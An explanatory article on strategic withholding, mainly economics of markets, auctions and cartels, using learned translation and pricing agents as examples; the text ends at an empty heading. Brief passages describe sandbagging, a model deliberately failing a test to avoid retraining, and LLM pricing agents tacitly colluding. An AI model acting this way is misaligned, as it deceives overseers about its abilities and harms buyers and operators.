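# Withholding performance to change the reward: when learned agents and their operators gain by doing less

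## What withholding is, and how it differs from shirking and collusion

Withholding means supplying less, or worse, than one profitably could at the going reward, in order to change that reward. Economists have studied it most closely in electricity markets. A company that owns several power stations can sometimes earn more by leaving one idle, because the price rises and its other stations sell at the higher price. The regulator Ofgem warned against this kind of conduct in *Capacity withholding in the capacity market* (2025), a letter to companies that bid in the British auctions for guaranteed generating capacity. It reminded them not to make supply look smaller than it was to get a higher price for the units that still won a contract.

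The same opportunity can arise under any *mechanism*, meaning a fixed or learned rule that turns what participants do or report into prices, rewards or allocations. Examples include an auction, the formula a ride-hailing app uses to set fares, and a company's habit of setting next year's sales target from this year's sales. The participants may be people, firms or *learned agents*, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training or feedback. A learned agent acts for an *operator*, the person or firm that deploys it and receives its gains. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted generative AI tools for pricing, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024).

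### Eight tasks instead of ten

Suppose a company deploys a learned agent on an online platform that hands out translation tasks. The agent can normally finish ten tasks a day, but today it finishes eight. There are at least five possible reasons.

An agent may stop after eight tasks because it can't do more that day, perhaps because the server is slow or the other two texts are in a language it handles badly. Or more work may not be worth it, as when the platform pays $10 a task and the ninth and tenth would each use $12 of computing time. Shirking belongs with this second reason. A worker on a flat wage who does less because the work is tiresome and nobody checks is avoiding effort and isn't trying to change the wage.

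The remaining reasons all involve the reward. One is the *current-price* route, in which the platform pays more per task when supply falls. If it pays $10 a task for ten tasks and $13 a task for eight, supplying eight brings in $104 instead of $100.

The gain may instead come through *later terms*. If the platform sets next month's quota from this month's count, a low count now keeps the quota low. Economists call the resulting loss of effort the ratchet effect. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models such a case, where a regulator offers people incentives to choose a sustainable alternative and estimates each person's profile from past choices. People can imitate another profile, at some loss to themselves, to change the incentives the regulator offers later.

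Finally, in the *selection* route, the platform may use the count as a score to decide which agent gets which work. An agent that scores eight might avoid the long overnight jobs that the platform gives to its top scorers. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test whose result decides later treatment, can work this way.

Only these last three reasons are withholding. The test is whether the agent would still hold back if doing less could not change the price, the quota or the assignment of jobs. If the price is fixed at $10 per task, ten tasks earn $100 and eight earn $80, so an agent that was holding back to raise the price returns to ten. Fixing the quota or the assignment of jobs likewise removes the other two reasons. The remaining reasons for doing less still apply, since the server is still slow and the $12 tasks still lose money.

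The test has a simple mathematical form. In a Cournot game, the standard model of sellers who choose quantities, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cournot Games* (2020) gives seller *i* the profit

π_i = p(X) · x_i − C_i(x_i)

where x_i is the seller's own output, X is the output of all sellers together, p(X) is the market price at that total and C_i is the seller's cost. Now replace p(X) with a constant. If the seller would choose a larger x_i, the difference is the amount withheld. Xu, Sánchez Canales and colleagues (2025), in *Market power abuse in wholesale electricity markets*, put this comparison to work on German power stations. They estimated what each unit would have generated if its owner had taken the market price as given, allowing for start-up costs and reported outages, and compared that with what the unit did generate.

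The test still works when holding back is profitable only because of costs and the price response together. Suppose each task costs $6, and completing eight tasks instead of ten raises the price per task from $10 to $12. The agent earns $48 after costs from eight tasks and $40 from ten, so holding back pays. It would not pay if the tasks were free, because eight would earn $96 and ten would earn $100. With the price frozen at $10, the agent would finish all ten, so the test correctly classifies this as withholding.

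The case is harder when a single task moves the price a lot. Suppose the ninth task again costs $12, but the price is $13 if the agent finishes eight tasks and $11.50 if it finishes nine. With the price frozen at $13, the ninth task looks profitable, but finishing it would push the price below its cost. The agent therefore has an innocent reason to stop at eight, and whether stopping counts as withholding depends on which price is frozen.

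Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a closely related test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not light the fire if he were getting the money anyway, so he intended to collect it. The car's destruction was a side effect, because he would light the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. If the translation agent were guaranteed $13 a task for ten tasks, it would finish all ten, so it stopped at eight to get the higher price. One can check this from behaviour alone, but only if the agent adapts well when conditions change, and a learned agent may not.

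### Cutting output and raising the price

Regulators distinguish two forms of withholding. *Physical withholding* means keeping available capacity off the market. *Economic withholding* means offering it at a price so far above its cost that nobody uses it. Li and Tesfatsion (2009), in *Capacity Withholding in Restructured Wholesale Power Markets*, simulated an electricity market in which each generating company reports a maximum capacity and a cost schedule to the market operator. A company withholds physically by reporting a maximum below its true capacity, and economically by reporting costs above its true costs.

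Offering less and asking a higher price have the same result because buyers' demand ties price and quantity together. If buyers take ten tasks at $10 and eight at $13, a lone seller can offer only eight tasks and let the price rise to $13, or ask $13 and let buyers cut back to eight. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that found the two forms differ only in the seller's circumstances, not in strategy. A high offer stays in the auction records, whereas a seller who leaves capacity idle usually needs a cover story, such as a breakdown.

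A two-generator example from Anderson (2025), in *Energy Storage Market Power & Strategic Withholding*, shows how large the gain can be. Both units have a true cost of $20 per megawatt-hour. When both offer at cost, each sells 25 megawatts at $20 and makes no profit. Unit A then raises its offer to $100. Its sales fall to 20, the market price jumps to $100 and its profit rises to $1,600. Unit B, which changed nothing, sells 30 and makes $2,400. (A would gain less if it had already sold part of its output through a forward contract, a sale at a price fixed in advance.)

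### Two agents and a payoff table

Unit B did better than the unit that held back, and this problem affects how groups of sellers behave. Suppose a second translation agent with the same abilities joins the platform, and ignore costs. Each agent can finish eight or ten tasks. The table shows two pricing rules. Under the sloping price, each task left unfinished raises the price by 75 cents. Under the stepped price, the platform pays $10 until the total falls to 16 and then pays $13.

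| Tasks finished by A and B | Sloping price | A earns, B earns | Stepped price | A earns, B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | $10.00 | $100, $100 | $10 | $100, $100 |
| 8 and 10 | $11.50 | $92, $115 | $10 | $80, $100 |
| 10 and 8 | $11.50 | $115, $92 | $10 | $100, $80 |
| 8 and 8 | $13.00 | $104, $104 | $13 | $104, $104 |

Under the sloping price, if A alone cuts back, it earns $92 instead of $100, because its cut now moves the price only half as far as when it was the sole supplier. B collects $115 and is a *free rider*, a participant who enjoys the higher reward without holding anything back. Each agent earns more by finishing ten, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both finished eight. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Its only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by changing its own alone, is for both to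 finish ten.

The stepped price produces a different game. Finishing ten earns $100 whatever the other agent does. Finishing eight earns $104 if the other also finishes eight, and $80 if it does not. Both finishing ten is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both finishing eight, since an agent that went back to ten would bring the price down and lose $4. This is a *stag hunt*, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Neither agent gains by free riding, but each may still finish ten because it doubts that the other will finish eight. A signal or a shared habit may be enough to remove that doubt.

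Sellers need not supply equal amounts in equilibrium, either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a small game in which two sellers choose whole-number quantities, and finds three equilibria. In one, each seller supplies three units. In the other two, one seller supplies two units and the other supplies four.

### Collusion, strikes and faked output

Collusion is one way out of the prisoner's dilemma. If the two agents meet every day, each can finish eight for as long as the other does, and go back to ten if the other does more. Joint restraint without any agreement or communication is called *tacit collusion*. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports it among simple learning programs that set prices. They learned to charge more than the competitive price, and sustained this by punishing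 deviations for a time and then gradually returning to cooperation.

Withholding does not require collusion, however. Unit A in Anderson's market acted alone and profited. ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, takes the same view in its *Guidance on the application of REMIT*, which explains the EU regulation against manipulation of wholesale energy markets. Under that guidance, companies can withhold capacity independently or together, and a company can break the regulation without an agreement with a competitor.

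An open strike is harder to distinguish from withholding because it also passes the test, since strikers would go back to work if their pay could not change. But strikers announce their demands and wait for a person to concede, and the stoppage must be visible to succeed. Withholding changes pay through a rule that responds to the quantity supplied, so nobody has to agree to the change. Drivers who log off together so that an app raises its fares fall somewhere in between, because they organise like strikers but rely on a formula to raise the fares.

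Faking output inflates an agent's measured count, whereas withholding lets the count fall below what the agent could achieve. An agent fakes output if, for example, it finishes eight translations and submits two pages of nonsense to make ten, to collect a reward it did not earn. Both may involve lying. Ofgem, for instance, was concerned that a provider might understate what a plant can deliver. That lie would hide real capacity, while the translation agent claims work it has not done.

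### How learned agents choose

Two kinds of learned agent appear in most of the research. The older kind is the Q-learner, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. It keeps a table with one number for each combination of situation and action, which estimates the total reward that will follow. The situation might be yesterday's price, and the action the number of tasks to finish. Usually the program takes the action with the highest number, and now and then it tries another at random. After receiving a reward r, it updates the entry for what it just did:

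new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (r + γ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives to future rewards. With α at 0.1 and γ at zero, an estimate of $90 for finishing eight tasks moves to $91.40 after a day that pays $104. Nothing in the table represents a pricing rule or a rival. If eight tasks keep paying better than ten, the entry for eight ends up higher and the program finishes eight. With γ at zero, the program cannot learn to hold back to influence next month's quota, because the update doesn't include next month's reward.

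A large language model is a program that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then to give responses that people find satisfactory. An agent built on one works from written instructions. In the experiments of Fish and colleagues, two such agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each round, an agent's prompt contained its goal (to maximise long-run profit), its costs, the prices from up to 100 past rounds with its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written the round before. The agent then wrote out its reasoning, new notes and a price. The notes were its only memory apart from the market history. When the researchers replaced them with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. No instruction suggested collusion, but the agents still settled on prices above the Nash equilibrium.

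The difference affects how one runs the test with a frozen reward. A Q-learner that trained while the price responded will keep finishing eight after the price stops responding, until new rewards change its table, so one has to retrain it before interpreting the result. With a language-model agent, one can state in the prompt that the price is fixed and see what it does.

It also matters whether the gain goes only to the operator or also serves as the agent's training reward. In Li and Tesfatsion's market, each company's program learns from the company's daily earnings, so training strengthens any withholding that raises them. The agents studied by Fish and colleagues earned profits for their firms, but those profits were never used to train the models. If such an agent holds back, the cause must be its prompt, the market history or its earlier training. Changing the market's rules would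 retrain agents like Li and Tesfatsion's over time, but would affect agents like Fish and colleagues' only through what they read.

The operator's and the agent's interests can also conflict. A model that fails a test on purpose to avoid retraining may serve some goal of its own at its operator's expense. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), operators instead manipulate their agents. Two firms each tell a learning agent their production cost, and the agents then choose quantities to keep *regret* low. Regret is how much less a learning rule earned than the best single choice would have earned in hindsight. The price is 1 minus total output, and the true cost is 1/2 per unit. With honest reports, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. A firm that alone reports a cost of 3/8 earns 1/32, because its agent produces more and the rival's agent produces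 less. But both firms have this incentive, and when both act on it, each reports 2/5, produces 1/5 and earns only 1/50.

These firms gain by producing too much, which is the opposite of withholding. Firms can also withhold by giving their agents false costs. If both firms overstated their costs as 5/8, each agent would produce 1/8 and each firm would earn 1/32. Each agent would be doing its best with the cost it was given, so the operators would be withholding through agents that were not themselves withholding. European energy law does not excuse operators on that ground. Under ACER's guidance, anyone who trades with an algorithm is responsible for its behaviour on the market, even when the harm comes from poor design.

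## When one seller earns more by producing less

A seller that holds units back gives up the profit on those units and collects a higher price on the rest. Suppose it could sell q units at price p, each unit costs c to produce, and holding back h of them raises the price by r. If every unit sells at the same market price, holding back pays when

r × (q − h) > (p − c) × h

The left side is the price rise times the units still sold at that price. The right side is the margin lost on the units held back.

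Suppose the price in a market, in dollars, is 100 minus total output. Rivals supply 30 units whatever the price, and the seller can produce up to 40 units at $10 each. If it produces 40, the price is $30 and its profit is $800. If it produces only 30, the price rises to $40 and its profit to $900. The seller earns an extra $10 on each of the 30 units it still sells, or $300, and loses a $20 profit on each of the 10 units it doesn't produce, or $200.

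### Residual demand

The size of the price rise depends on rivals as well as buyers. Economists combine the two in *residual demand*, the demand left for one seller after all the others have supplied. In the example, the price is 70 minus the seller's own output, so each unit it holds back adds $1 to the price. If b stands for this slope, holding back h units raises the price by b × h, and the condition becomes

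b × (q − h) > p − c

For a very small cut, h hardly matters, and the seller gains by cutting a little more as long as b × q is larger than its margin. At 40 units, b × q is $40 and the margin is $20, so the seller should cut. At 30 units both are $30, so it should stop. Cutting further to 20 units would raise the price to $50 but bring the profit back down to $800.

The result changes if rivals add one unit for every dollar the price rises above $30, even though the seller's costs and customers stay the same. Holding back 10 units now raises the price by only $5, because buyers take five fewer units and rivals supply five more. The seller's profit falls from $800 to $750. With a slope of one half, b × q at 40 units equals the $20 margin, so the seller does best to sell everything.

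Anderson applies the same reasoning to a seller's whole offer schedule, the quantity it offers at each possible price. Suppose a seller that ignores its own effect on the price would increase its offer by *a* units for each extra dollar in price, and each extra unit it sells lowers the price by *b* dollars. A seller that takes this effect into account divides the quantity it offers at every price by 1 + *ab*. If *a* and *b* are both 1, it offers half as much.

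### Sellers the market cannot do without

A seller is *pivotal* if the other sellers together cannot meet demand. Unit A in Anderson's two-generator example was pivotal because buyers needed 50 megawatts and Unit B supplied only 30. The other 20 had to come from A, at any price up to the market's cap.

A seller doesn't have to be pivotal to gain from withholding. In the example with 40 units, buyers got everything they were willing to pay for at $40, but some bought less. If buyers don't respond to price at all, only rivals' spare capacity can limit what a seller charges. This is why Li and Tesfatsion varied the share of demand that responds to price, from none to all, while keeping the maximum possible demand the same.

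Location can also increase a seller's market power. In another version of Anderson's example, Unit A offers electricity at $40. When electricity can flow freely between the two generators' locations, A sells 20 megawatts and earns $400, and Unit B also receives the $40 price. When the line between them is full, A sells 27 megawatts and earns $540, but B no longer benefits from A's higher price. It receives only $20 and makes no profit.

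### Why forward sales remove the motive

A seller gains from a higher market price only on the units it sells at that price. Suppose the seller with 40 units has already sold 20 of them through a forward contract at $30 each.

| Units produced | Market price | Profit with no forward sales | Profit with 20 units sold forward at $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $30 | $800 | $800 |
| 35 | $35 | $875 | $775 |
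| 30 | $40 | $900 | $700 |

Holding back 10 units now lowers profit by $100 instead of raising it by $100. The seller still loses $200 in margin, but the $10 price rise applies to only 10 units instead of 30. With f units sold forward, the seller compares b × (q − f) with its margin. At 40 units both are $20, so 40 is its best output. The forward price does not affect this choice because the seller receives it either way. A seller that has sold more forward than it produces prefers a low market price because it must buy the shortfall.

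*Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency* (Allaz and Vila, 1993) shows why two competing sellers might both give up a profitable option. *Forward trading and collusion in oligopoly* (Liski and Montero, 2004) sets out the equations, which are easy to apply to the market above. If there are two sellers, each with a cost of $10 and no limit on capacity, then without forward trading each produces 30 units and earns $900.

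If only one of them can sell forward, its best choice is to sell 22.5 units that way. It then has less reason to protect the market price and produces 45 units. The rival expects this and cuts its own output to 22.5. The forward seller earns $1,012.50 and the rival earns $506.25. But both sellers have the same incentive to sell forward. When both can, each sells 18 units in advance and produces 36, the price drops to $28, and each earns only $648. Buyers of the forward contracts foresee the low price and won't pay more.

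Further rounds of forward trading push the price down further. With N rounds before production, it is

c + (a − c) / (3 + 2N)

where a is the price at which buyers would buy nothing, $100 in this market. Ten rounds bring the price to about $13.91, and it approaches the $10 cost as the number of rounds grows. This limit depends on straight-line demand and constant costs. Breitmoser (2012), in *Allaz-Vila competition with non-linear costs or demands*, studied curved demand and rising costs and found that competition still intensifies, but the price does not fall all the way to the competitive level.

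There is good evidence that contracts restrain sellers once they hold them. A hedge contract, like a forward sale, fixes what a generator receives for a set quantity. Wolak (2001), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Hedge Contracts on Bidding Behavior*, modelled how a generator's best bid changes with its hedge contracts, and used bids and contract holdings from the Australian electricity market to show that these contracts reduce market power.

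Sellers may not choose to sign such contracts. Kujal and Rassenti had people play the roles of competing sellers in a laboratory. Inexperienced players behaved roughly as Allaz and Vila predicted. Experienced players stayed out of the forward market, and pairs of them held output down almost to the level a monopolist would choose.

Liski and Montero argue that forward sales can help sellers that meet repeatedly keep prices high, because a seller that undercuts the others can capture only the part of the market not already sold forward. In their model with price-setting firms, sellers without forward trading can sustain the monopoly price only if they value next period's profit at least half as much as today's. If they sell all their output one period ahead, a third is enough. A regulator can reverse this effect by requiring large forward sales. So forward contracts remove a lone seller's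 motive to withhold, but the opportunity to trade forward may not be enough to make sellers take on the contracts.

### Buyers who ask for less

Buyers can similarly ask for fewer units to keep the price down, which economists call *demand reduction*. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with an auction of two identical items to two bidders. Each bidder submits one bid for a first item and another for a second. The two highest bids win, and the winners pay the highest losing bid for each item they win.

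Suppose Ann values each of two items at $60 and Ben values each at $50. If both bid their true value for one item and zero for the other, each wins one item. The highest losing bid is zero, so they pay nothing and Ann gains $60. If Ann instead bids $60 for both items, she wins both, but the highest losing bid is Ben's $50. She pays $100 for items worth $120 to her and gains only $20. Her bid for the second item raises the price of the first, just as selling one more unit lowers the price a seller gets for its other units.

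Ann has no reason to bid less than the first item is worth to her, because that bid sets the price only when it loses, and then she buys nothing. A bidder who wants only one item can therefore bid its full value. The incentive to bid less begins with the second item.

Ausubel and colleagues show that bidding zero for the second item is an equilibrium even when neither bidder knows the other's value. If each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the seller receives nothing, and the two items together are worth an average of $100 to the winners. Giving both items to the bidder who values them more would raise that average to $133.33. In another equilibrium, both bidders bid their true values for both items, but this equilibrium disappears if a second item is worth less to them than the first, as it often would be.

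### Television stations held out of an auction

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ran an auction in 2016 and 2017 to buy back licences from television stations and sell the airwaves to mobile phone companies. Many broadcasters owned more than one station, so they could keep one out of the auction to get a higher price for another. Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, estimated how much this could have cost the government.

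The FCC started with a high price and lowered it round by round. A station could drop out at any time and stay on the air. The FCC then had to find it a channel, and fewer channels would remain after the auction. As soon as the FCC could no longer guarantee a channel for a station still bidding, it bought that station at the current price. A station that dropped out early took up space, which could force the FCC to buy other stations while the price was still high.

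Doraszelski and colleagues give an example with three stations, only one of which can stay on the air. One company owns two of them, worth 100 and 300 to it if they keep broadcasting, and another company owns the third, worth 500. The price starts at 900 and falls. If each station drops out when the price reaches its value, the 500 station leaves first and takes the only channel. The FCC buys the other two at 500 each, and their owner makes a profit of 600. If this owner instead withdraws its 300 station at the start, the FCC must buy the remaining two at 900 each, and the owner makes a profit of 800 from selling one station.

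The company gains 400 from the higher price on the station it still sells and loses a margin of 200 on the one it holds back, so the condition for a single seller is met. Withholding also works because it makes the other two stations pivotal. The FCC has to buy two of the three stations, so once the company withholds one, the FCC must buy both of the others. It buys two stations in either case, but its bill rises from 1,000 to 1,800. The rival company, which did nothing differently, makes 400 instead of zero.

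To measure the effect nationally, Doraszelski and colleagues studied 1,670 eligible stations with 482 owners. They estimated each station's value to its owner from data on advertising, costs and past station sales, then simulated the auction with 100 sets of random draws for these values. In one version, owners kept every station in the auction until the price fell to its value. In the other, a company with several stations in the same local market could also withhold some of them. The researchers looked for every equilibrium in each of 202 local markets and averaged the payouts.

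| Airwaves the FCC wants to clear | Payout with honest bidding | Payout with withholding | Increase for all owners | Increase for owners with one station in the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 megahertz (opening target) | $15.8 billion | $22.5 billion | 42.4% | 40.5% |
| 84 megahertz (final target) | $2.5 billion | $2.8 billion | 13.5% | 12.9% |

The increase is smaller for the lower target because the FCC can meet it with cheap stations, whose values are close together. When an owner withholds one, the next cheapest station costs only slightly more. At the higher target the FCC needs some expensive stations, and the price rises more steeply.

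Withholding a few stations can have a large effect. Of the 498 stations that shared an owner with another in the same market, owners needed to hold back only about 39 at the higher target and 29 at the lower one. In one simulated outcome for Philadelphia, the investment company NRJ gave up a $40.6 million profit on a small station by holding it back, which raised its profit on its other station by $51.8 million. The total payout in Philadelphia rose from about $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion, so NRJ's net gain of $11.2 million was a small part of what its withholding cost the government.

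These results measure the incentive to withhold and its likely effect, but do not establish which owners withheld stations. The simulation also predicts far smaller payouts than the $10.1 billion the FCC paid, partly because it assumes that all 1,670 eligible stations took part, when only 898 did. With the actual participants, the predicted payout rises to $4.8 billion and the increase from withholding falls to 9.8%. But the simulation leaves out owners who withhold a station in one city to raise prices in a neighbouring one. Allowing NRJ to do this with one extra station raised payouts in Philadelphia by 6.3%.

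Three investment companies, including NRJ, bought 48 stations before the auction. They sold 19 to the FCC, typically at a large profit, and soon afterwards sold 26 to other buyers at a loss. Doraszelski and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with a plan simply to resell every station to the FCC. But in their simulation the same companies sell about 19 stations to the FCC even when everyone bids honestly, so the stations they didn't sell to the FCC are weak evidence of withholding.

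Chain-owned stations were also less likely to take part (40%) than independently owned stations (54%). Withholding could explain this difference, but several commercial chains had said early on that they had little interest in selling.

### Throwing goods away

Owners who hold back a power station or a television station still get some value from it. The power company saves fuel, and the television station stays on the air. *A note on Gale's example* (Aumann and Peleg, 1974) showed that a trader can gain even by destroying goods and getting nothing for them.

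In Wikipedia's *Throw away paradox* example, Alice has 20 units of one good, say apples, and Bob has 10 units of another, say pears. At a market price of 8 apples per pear, Alice trades 16 apples for 2 pears and is left with 4 apples and 2 pears. If she throws away 10 apples before the market opens, and the two traders have the same tastes and value the goods symmetrically, they trade one for one and each finishes with 5 apples and 5 pears. Alice then has more of both goods than if she had kept all her apples.

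These numbers follow if an extra apple is worth (y/x)³ pears to someone who has x apples and y pears. An apple is then worth one eighth of a pear when there are twice as many apples as pears, and one pear when the quantities are equal. Alice's original 20 apples were therefore worth only 2.5 pears, while the 10 she keeps are worth 10. Bob is worse off, since he would have had 16 apples and 8 pears if she had kept all 20.

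Alice's choice counts as withholding because it would make no sense at a fixed price. If a pear always cost 8 apples, throwing away half her apples would halve her wealth. She also has to destroy the 10 apples before the market opens, rather than put them aside and decide later. Traders in this model take the price as given once the market opens, so she would then want to trade any apples she had saved.

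### Why small participants gain less, and when they still gain

A small seller gains little from a higher price because it has few other units to sell. Suppose ten separate owners each hold four of the 40 units from the first example. Total output is still 70 and the price $30. An owner that holds back one unit earns $1 more on each of its other three but loses the $20 margin on the unit it withheld. It would need more than 20 units left to sell for the cut to be profitable.

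The same is true of buyers. Ausubel and colleagues find that bidders in auctions where all winners pay the same price stop shading their bids as each becomes a negligible part of the market. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) found in experiments that adding bidders or items significantly weakens demand reduction. But an auction with many bidders can still have some large ones. Ausubel and colleagues note that the five largest bidders in US Treasury auctions typically buy nearly half of the securities.

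A small seller can also be powerful when capacity is tight. Suppose buyers need exactly 100 units at any price up to a cap of $1,000, and the other sellers can supply only 98. The remaining two must come from an owner that has four units, about 4% of total capacity. Each unit costs the owner $10. If it sells all four at $30, it makes $80. If it offers only two, at the cap, and the cap becomes the market price, it makes $1,980.

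This is a practical problem in electricity markets, where demand and the available power stations change through the day. ERCOT's *Comments of Texas Nodal Team (TNT) White Papers* (2004), on the design of the Texas electricity market, states that a supplier facing enough competition does best to bid close to its cost, but that no market can realistically provide that much competition at every hour and in every place.

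Small sellers may also have few close substitutes. In the television auction, the FCC could not freely swap one station for another because of interference between neighbouring stations. The three investment companies owned under 3% of the stations in the simulation, but with honest bidding at the final target, their stations set the price for nearly 10% of the stations the FCC bought.

A seller's effective size depends on who receives the gains from holding back. If one company buys out the ten owners, it has 40 units again and can profit by holding back ten of them. An operator with ten learned agents is in the same position if it trains or instructs them to maximise its total profit. An agent that learns only from the earnings on its own four units has no more reason to hold one back than each of the ten separate owners had.

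## When a joint cut in output pays a group

Sellers that cut output together can raise the price further than any one of them could alone. But sellers outside the group usually respond to the higher price by selling more. A joint cut can therefore leave the group worse off, even if every member keeps to it.

### How large the group has to be

In the market from the last section, the price in dollars is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs $10 to produce. If n Cournot sellers without capacity limits compete in this market, each produces 90/(n + 1) units in the Nash equilibrium and earns 90²/(n + 1)² dollars. With five sellers, each produces 15 units, the price is $25 and each earns $225.

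Now suppose m of the sellers form a coalition and choose their total output to maximise their joint profit. The coalition acts as one seller, so the market has n − m + 1 sellers instead of n. The coalition earns 90²/(n − m + 2)², while its members together used to earn m × 90²/(n + 1)². It gains only if

1/(n − m + 2)² > m/(n + 1)²

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds derived this condition for merging companies in *Losses from Merger* (1980), later published as *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (1983). With ten sellers, each earns $66.94 before any coalition forms. The table shows what happens after one forms.

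| Members out of ten sellers | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $40.50 | $81.00 |
| 5 | $33.06 | $165.31 |
| 8 | $63.28 | $506.25 |
| 9 | $100.00 | $900.00 |
| 10 | $202.50 | – |

Even eight of the ten firms lose if they cut output together. Nine gain, but the one firm outside the group then earns nine times as much as each member.

Five sellers are a borderline case. If four of them form a coalition, they cut their joint output from 60 units to 30. The outsider doubles its output from 15 to 30, and the price rises from $25 to $40. The coalition earns $900, exactly what its members earned before, and the outsider's profit rises from $225 to $900.

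Salant and colleagues show that, however many sellers there are, a coalition needs at least four out of five of them to break even. The share is higher in larger markets, and with 100 sellers a coalition needs 92 members to gain. These figures depend on straight-line demand and constant, equal costs. Economists have found that, for a wider range of demand curves, a coalition still needs more than half the market to gain unless joining together lowers its costs.

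### Why spare capacity outside the group matters

The coalition loses only because outsiders expand. If two of the five sellers form a coalition and the other three keep producing 15 units each, the coalition does best by cutting its output from 30 units to 22.5, which raises its profit from $450 to $506.25. If the outsiders can adjust their output, the coalition's profit falls to $324.

The same holds for any coalition of two or more. If outsiders keep their output fixed, the coalition gains when

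(m + 1)²/4 > m

which is the same as (m − 1)² > 0. This is true for every m except 1.

When outsiders do respond, they replace much of what the coalition withdraws. One outsider replaces half of each unit withdrawn, two replace two thirds, and eight replace eight ninths. Each extra outsider makes the coalition's residual demand flatter, so holding back a unit raises the price by less.

Even a little spare capacity among outsiders can make the cut unprofitable. Suppose the three outsiders can each produce at most 16 units, one more than before. They would all produce the extra unit, and the coalition of two could then earn at most $441, less than its original $450. So before a group withdraws supply, it needs to know how much more the others could supply at short notice. Drivers who log off together to raise fares face this problem if enough other drivers are nearby. Costs that rise with output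 act much like a capacity limit, because they make it expensive for outsiders to expand.

A coalition could avoid the loss by producing as much as before. But if outsiders kept their output unchanged, the coalition would gain by cutting back. Outsiders know this, so they expect a cut and increase their own output.

The coalition does better if it can commit to an output before the outsiders choose theirs. In the five-seller market, a coalition of four would commit to 45 units instead of 30. The outsider would produce 22.5, and the coalition would earn $1,012.50 instead of $900. A coalition of two would also gain by committing to 45 units, but that is 15 more than its members produced separately. Being able to commit therefore does not necessarily lead a small group to withhold output.

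### Why members keep to the cut

Even when a joint cut benefits the group, its members face a prisoner's dilemma. Tacit collusion can overcome it if they meet repeatedly. For example, two sellers in the same market might hold back output every period until one of them produces more, after which both return to the Nash equilibrium for good.

Three payoffs determine whether this works. If both sellers hold back, each produces 22.5 units, half of what a monopolist would choose, and earns $1,012.50 per period (C, for cooperation). If one seller deviates, its best choice is 33.75 units. The price then falls from $55 to $43.75, and the deviating seller earns $1,139.06 for one period (D). Afterwards each earns the Nash profit of $900 per period (N).

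The *discount factor*, written δ, is the value today of a dollar that arrives next period. Holding back is worthwhile if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ)

The left side is the value of earning C forever. The right side is one period of D followed by N forever. Rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

The deviating seller gains $126.56 once and then loses $112.50 in every later period. The condition therefore requires δ to be at least 9/17, or about 0.53. A problem set from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the same value for this game.

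This condition is easy to meet. If δ reflects only the interest rate, the condition holds for any rate up to 89% per period, and a period may be a day. But a seller that expects to leave the market soon has a lower δ, because it may be gone before it would lose the later profits.

Cooperation is harder with more sellers, because each has a smaller share of the joint profit to lose and more to gain from raising its output. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a textbook chapter on implicit cartels, shows that the discount factor δ needed to sustain cooperation rises towards 1 as the number of sellers grows, from about 0.64 for five sellers to 0.75 for ten and 0.96 for 100.

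Sellers whose δ is below the threshold can still agree on a smaller cut. With two sellers and a δ of 0.4, each can hold its output to about 24.4 units and earn $1,005, nearly as much as under the full cut. The sellers' impatience alone therefore does little to protect buyers in this market.

### Which cartels hold together

A member may also stay because its own departure would lower the price too much. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) studied a cartel that sets the price while outsiders take that price as given and sell as much as they profitably can. All firms have the same rising costs. Each outsider earns more than each member because it sells more at the same price.

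A cartel is *internally stable* if no member would earn more by leaving, and *externally stable* if no outsider would earn more by joining. For a cartel with k members, these conditions are

outsider's profit with k − 1 members ≤ member's profit with k members

member's profit with k + 1 members ≤ outsider's profit with k members

The table applies their worked example to an industry of ten firms, scaled so that each earns $125 when there is no cartel.

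| Cartel members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $126.30 | $127.50 |
| 3 | $127.90 | $130.80 |
| 4 | $130.20 | $135.60 |
| 9 | $156.70 | $196.50 |
| 10 | $166.70 | – |

A member of a three-firm cartel earns $127.90 and would earn $127.50 if it left. An outsider earns $130.80 and would earn $130.20 if it joined. Neither gains by switching, so three is a stable size. In this example, it is the only stable size for any industry with at least four firms.

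d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that a stable cartel always exists when the number of identical firms is finite. Start with one member and add an outsider whenever it would gain by joining. No member of the enlarged cartel wants to leave, because leaving would only undo a move that paid. The process ends when no outsider wants to join or none is left.

Small cartels can gain here, unlike in the Cournot model, because the cartel sets its price first and rising costs limit how far outsiders expand. But the stable cartel, with three firms out of ten, raises the price by only about 2%. If all ten firms joined, each would earn $166.70, but any one of them could earn $196.50 by leaving.

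That last comparison assumes the other nine firms stay together. If a firm thought its departure would break up the whole cartel, it would expect to earn $125 outside and would prefer to stay. A large cartel therefore needs a credible threat of collapse, as in the repeated game.

### What can break the agreement

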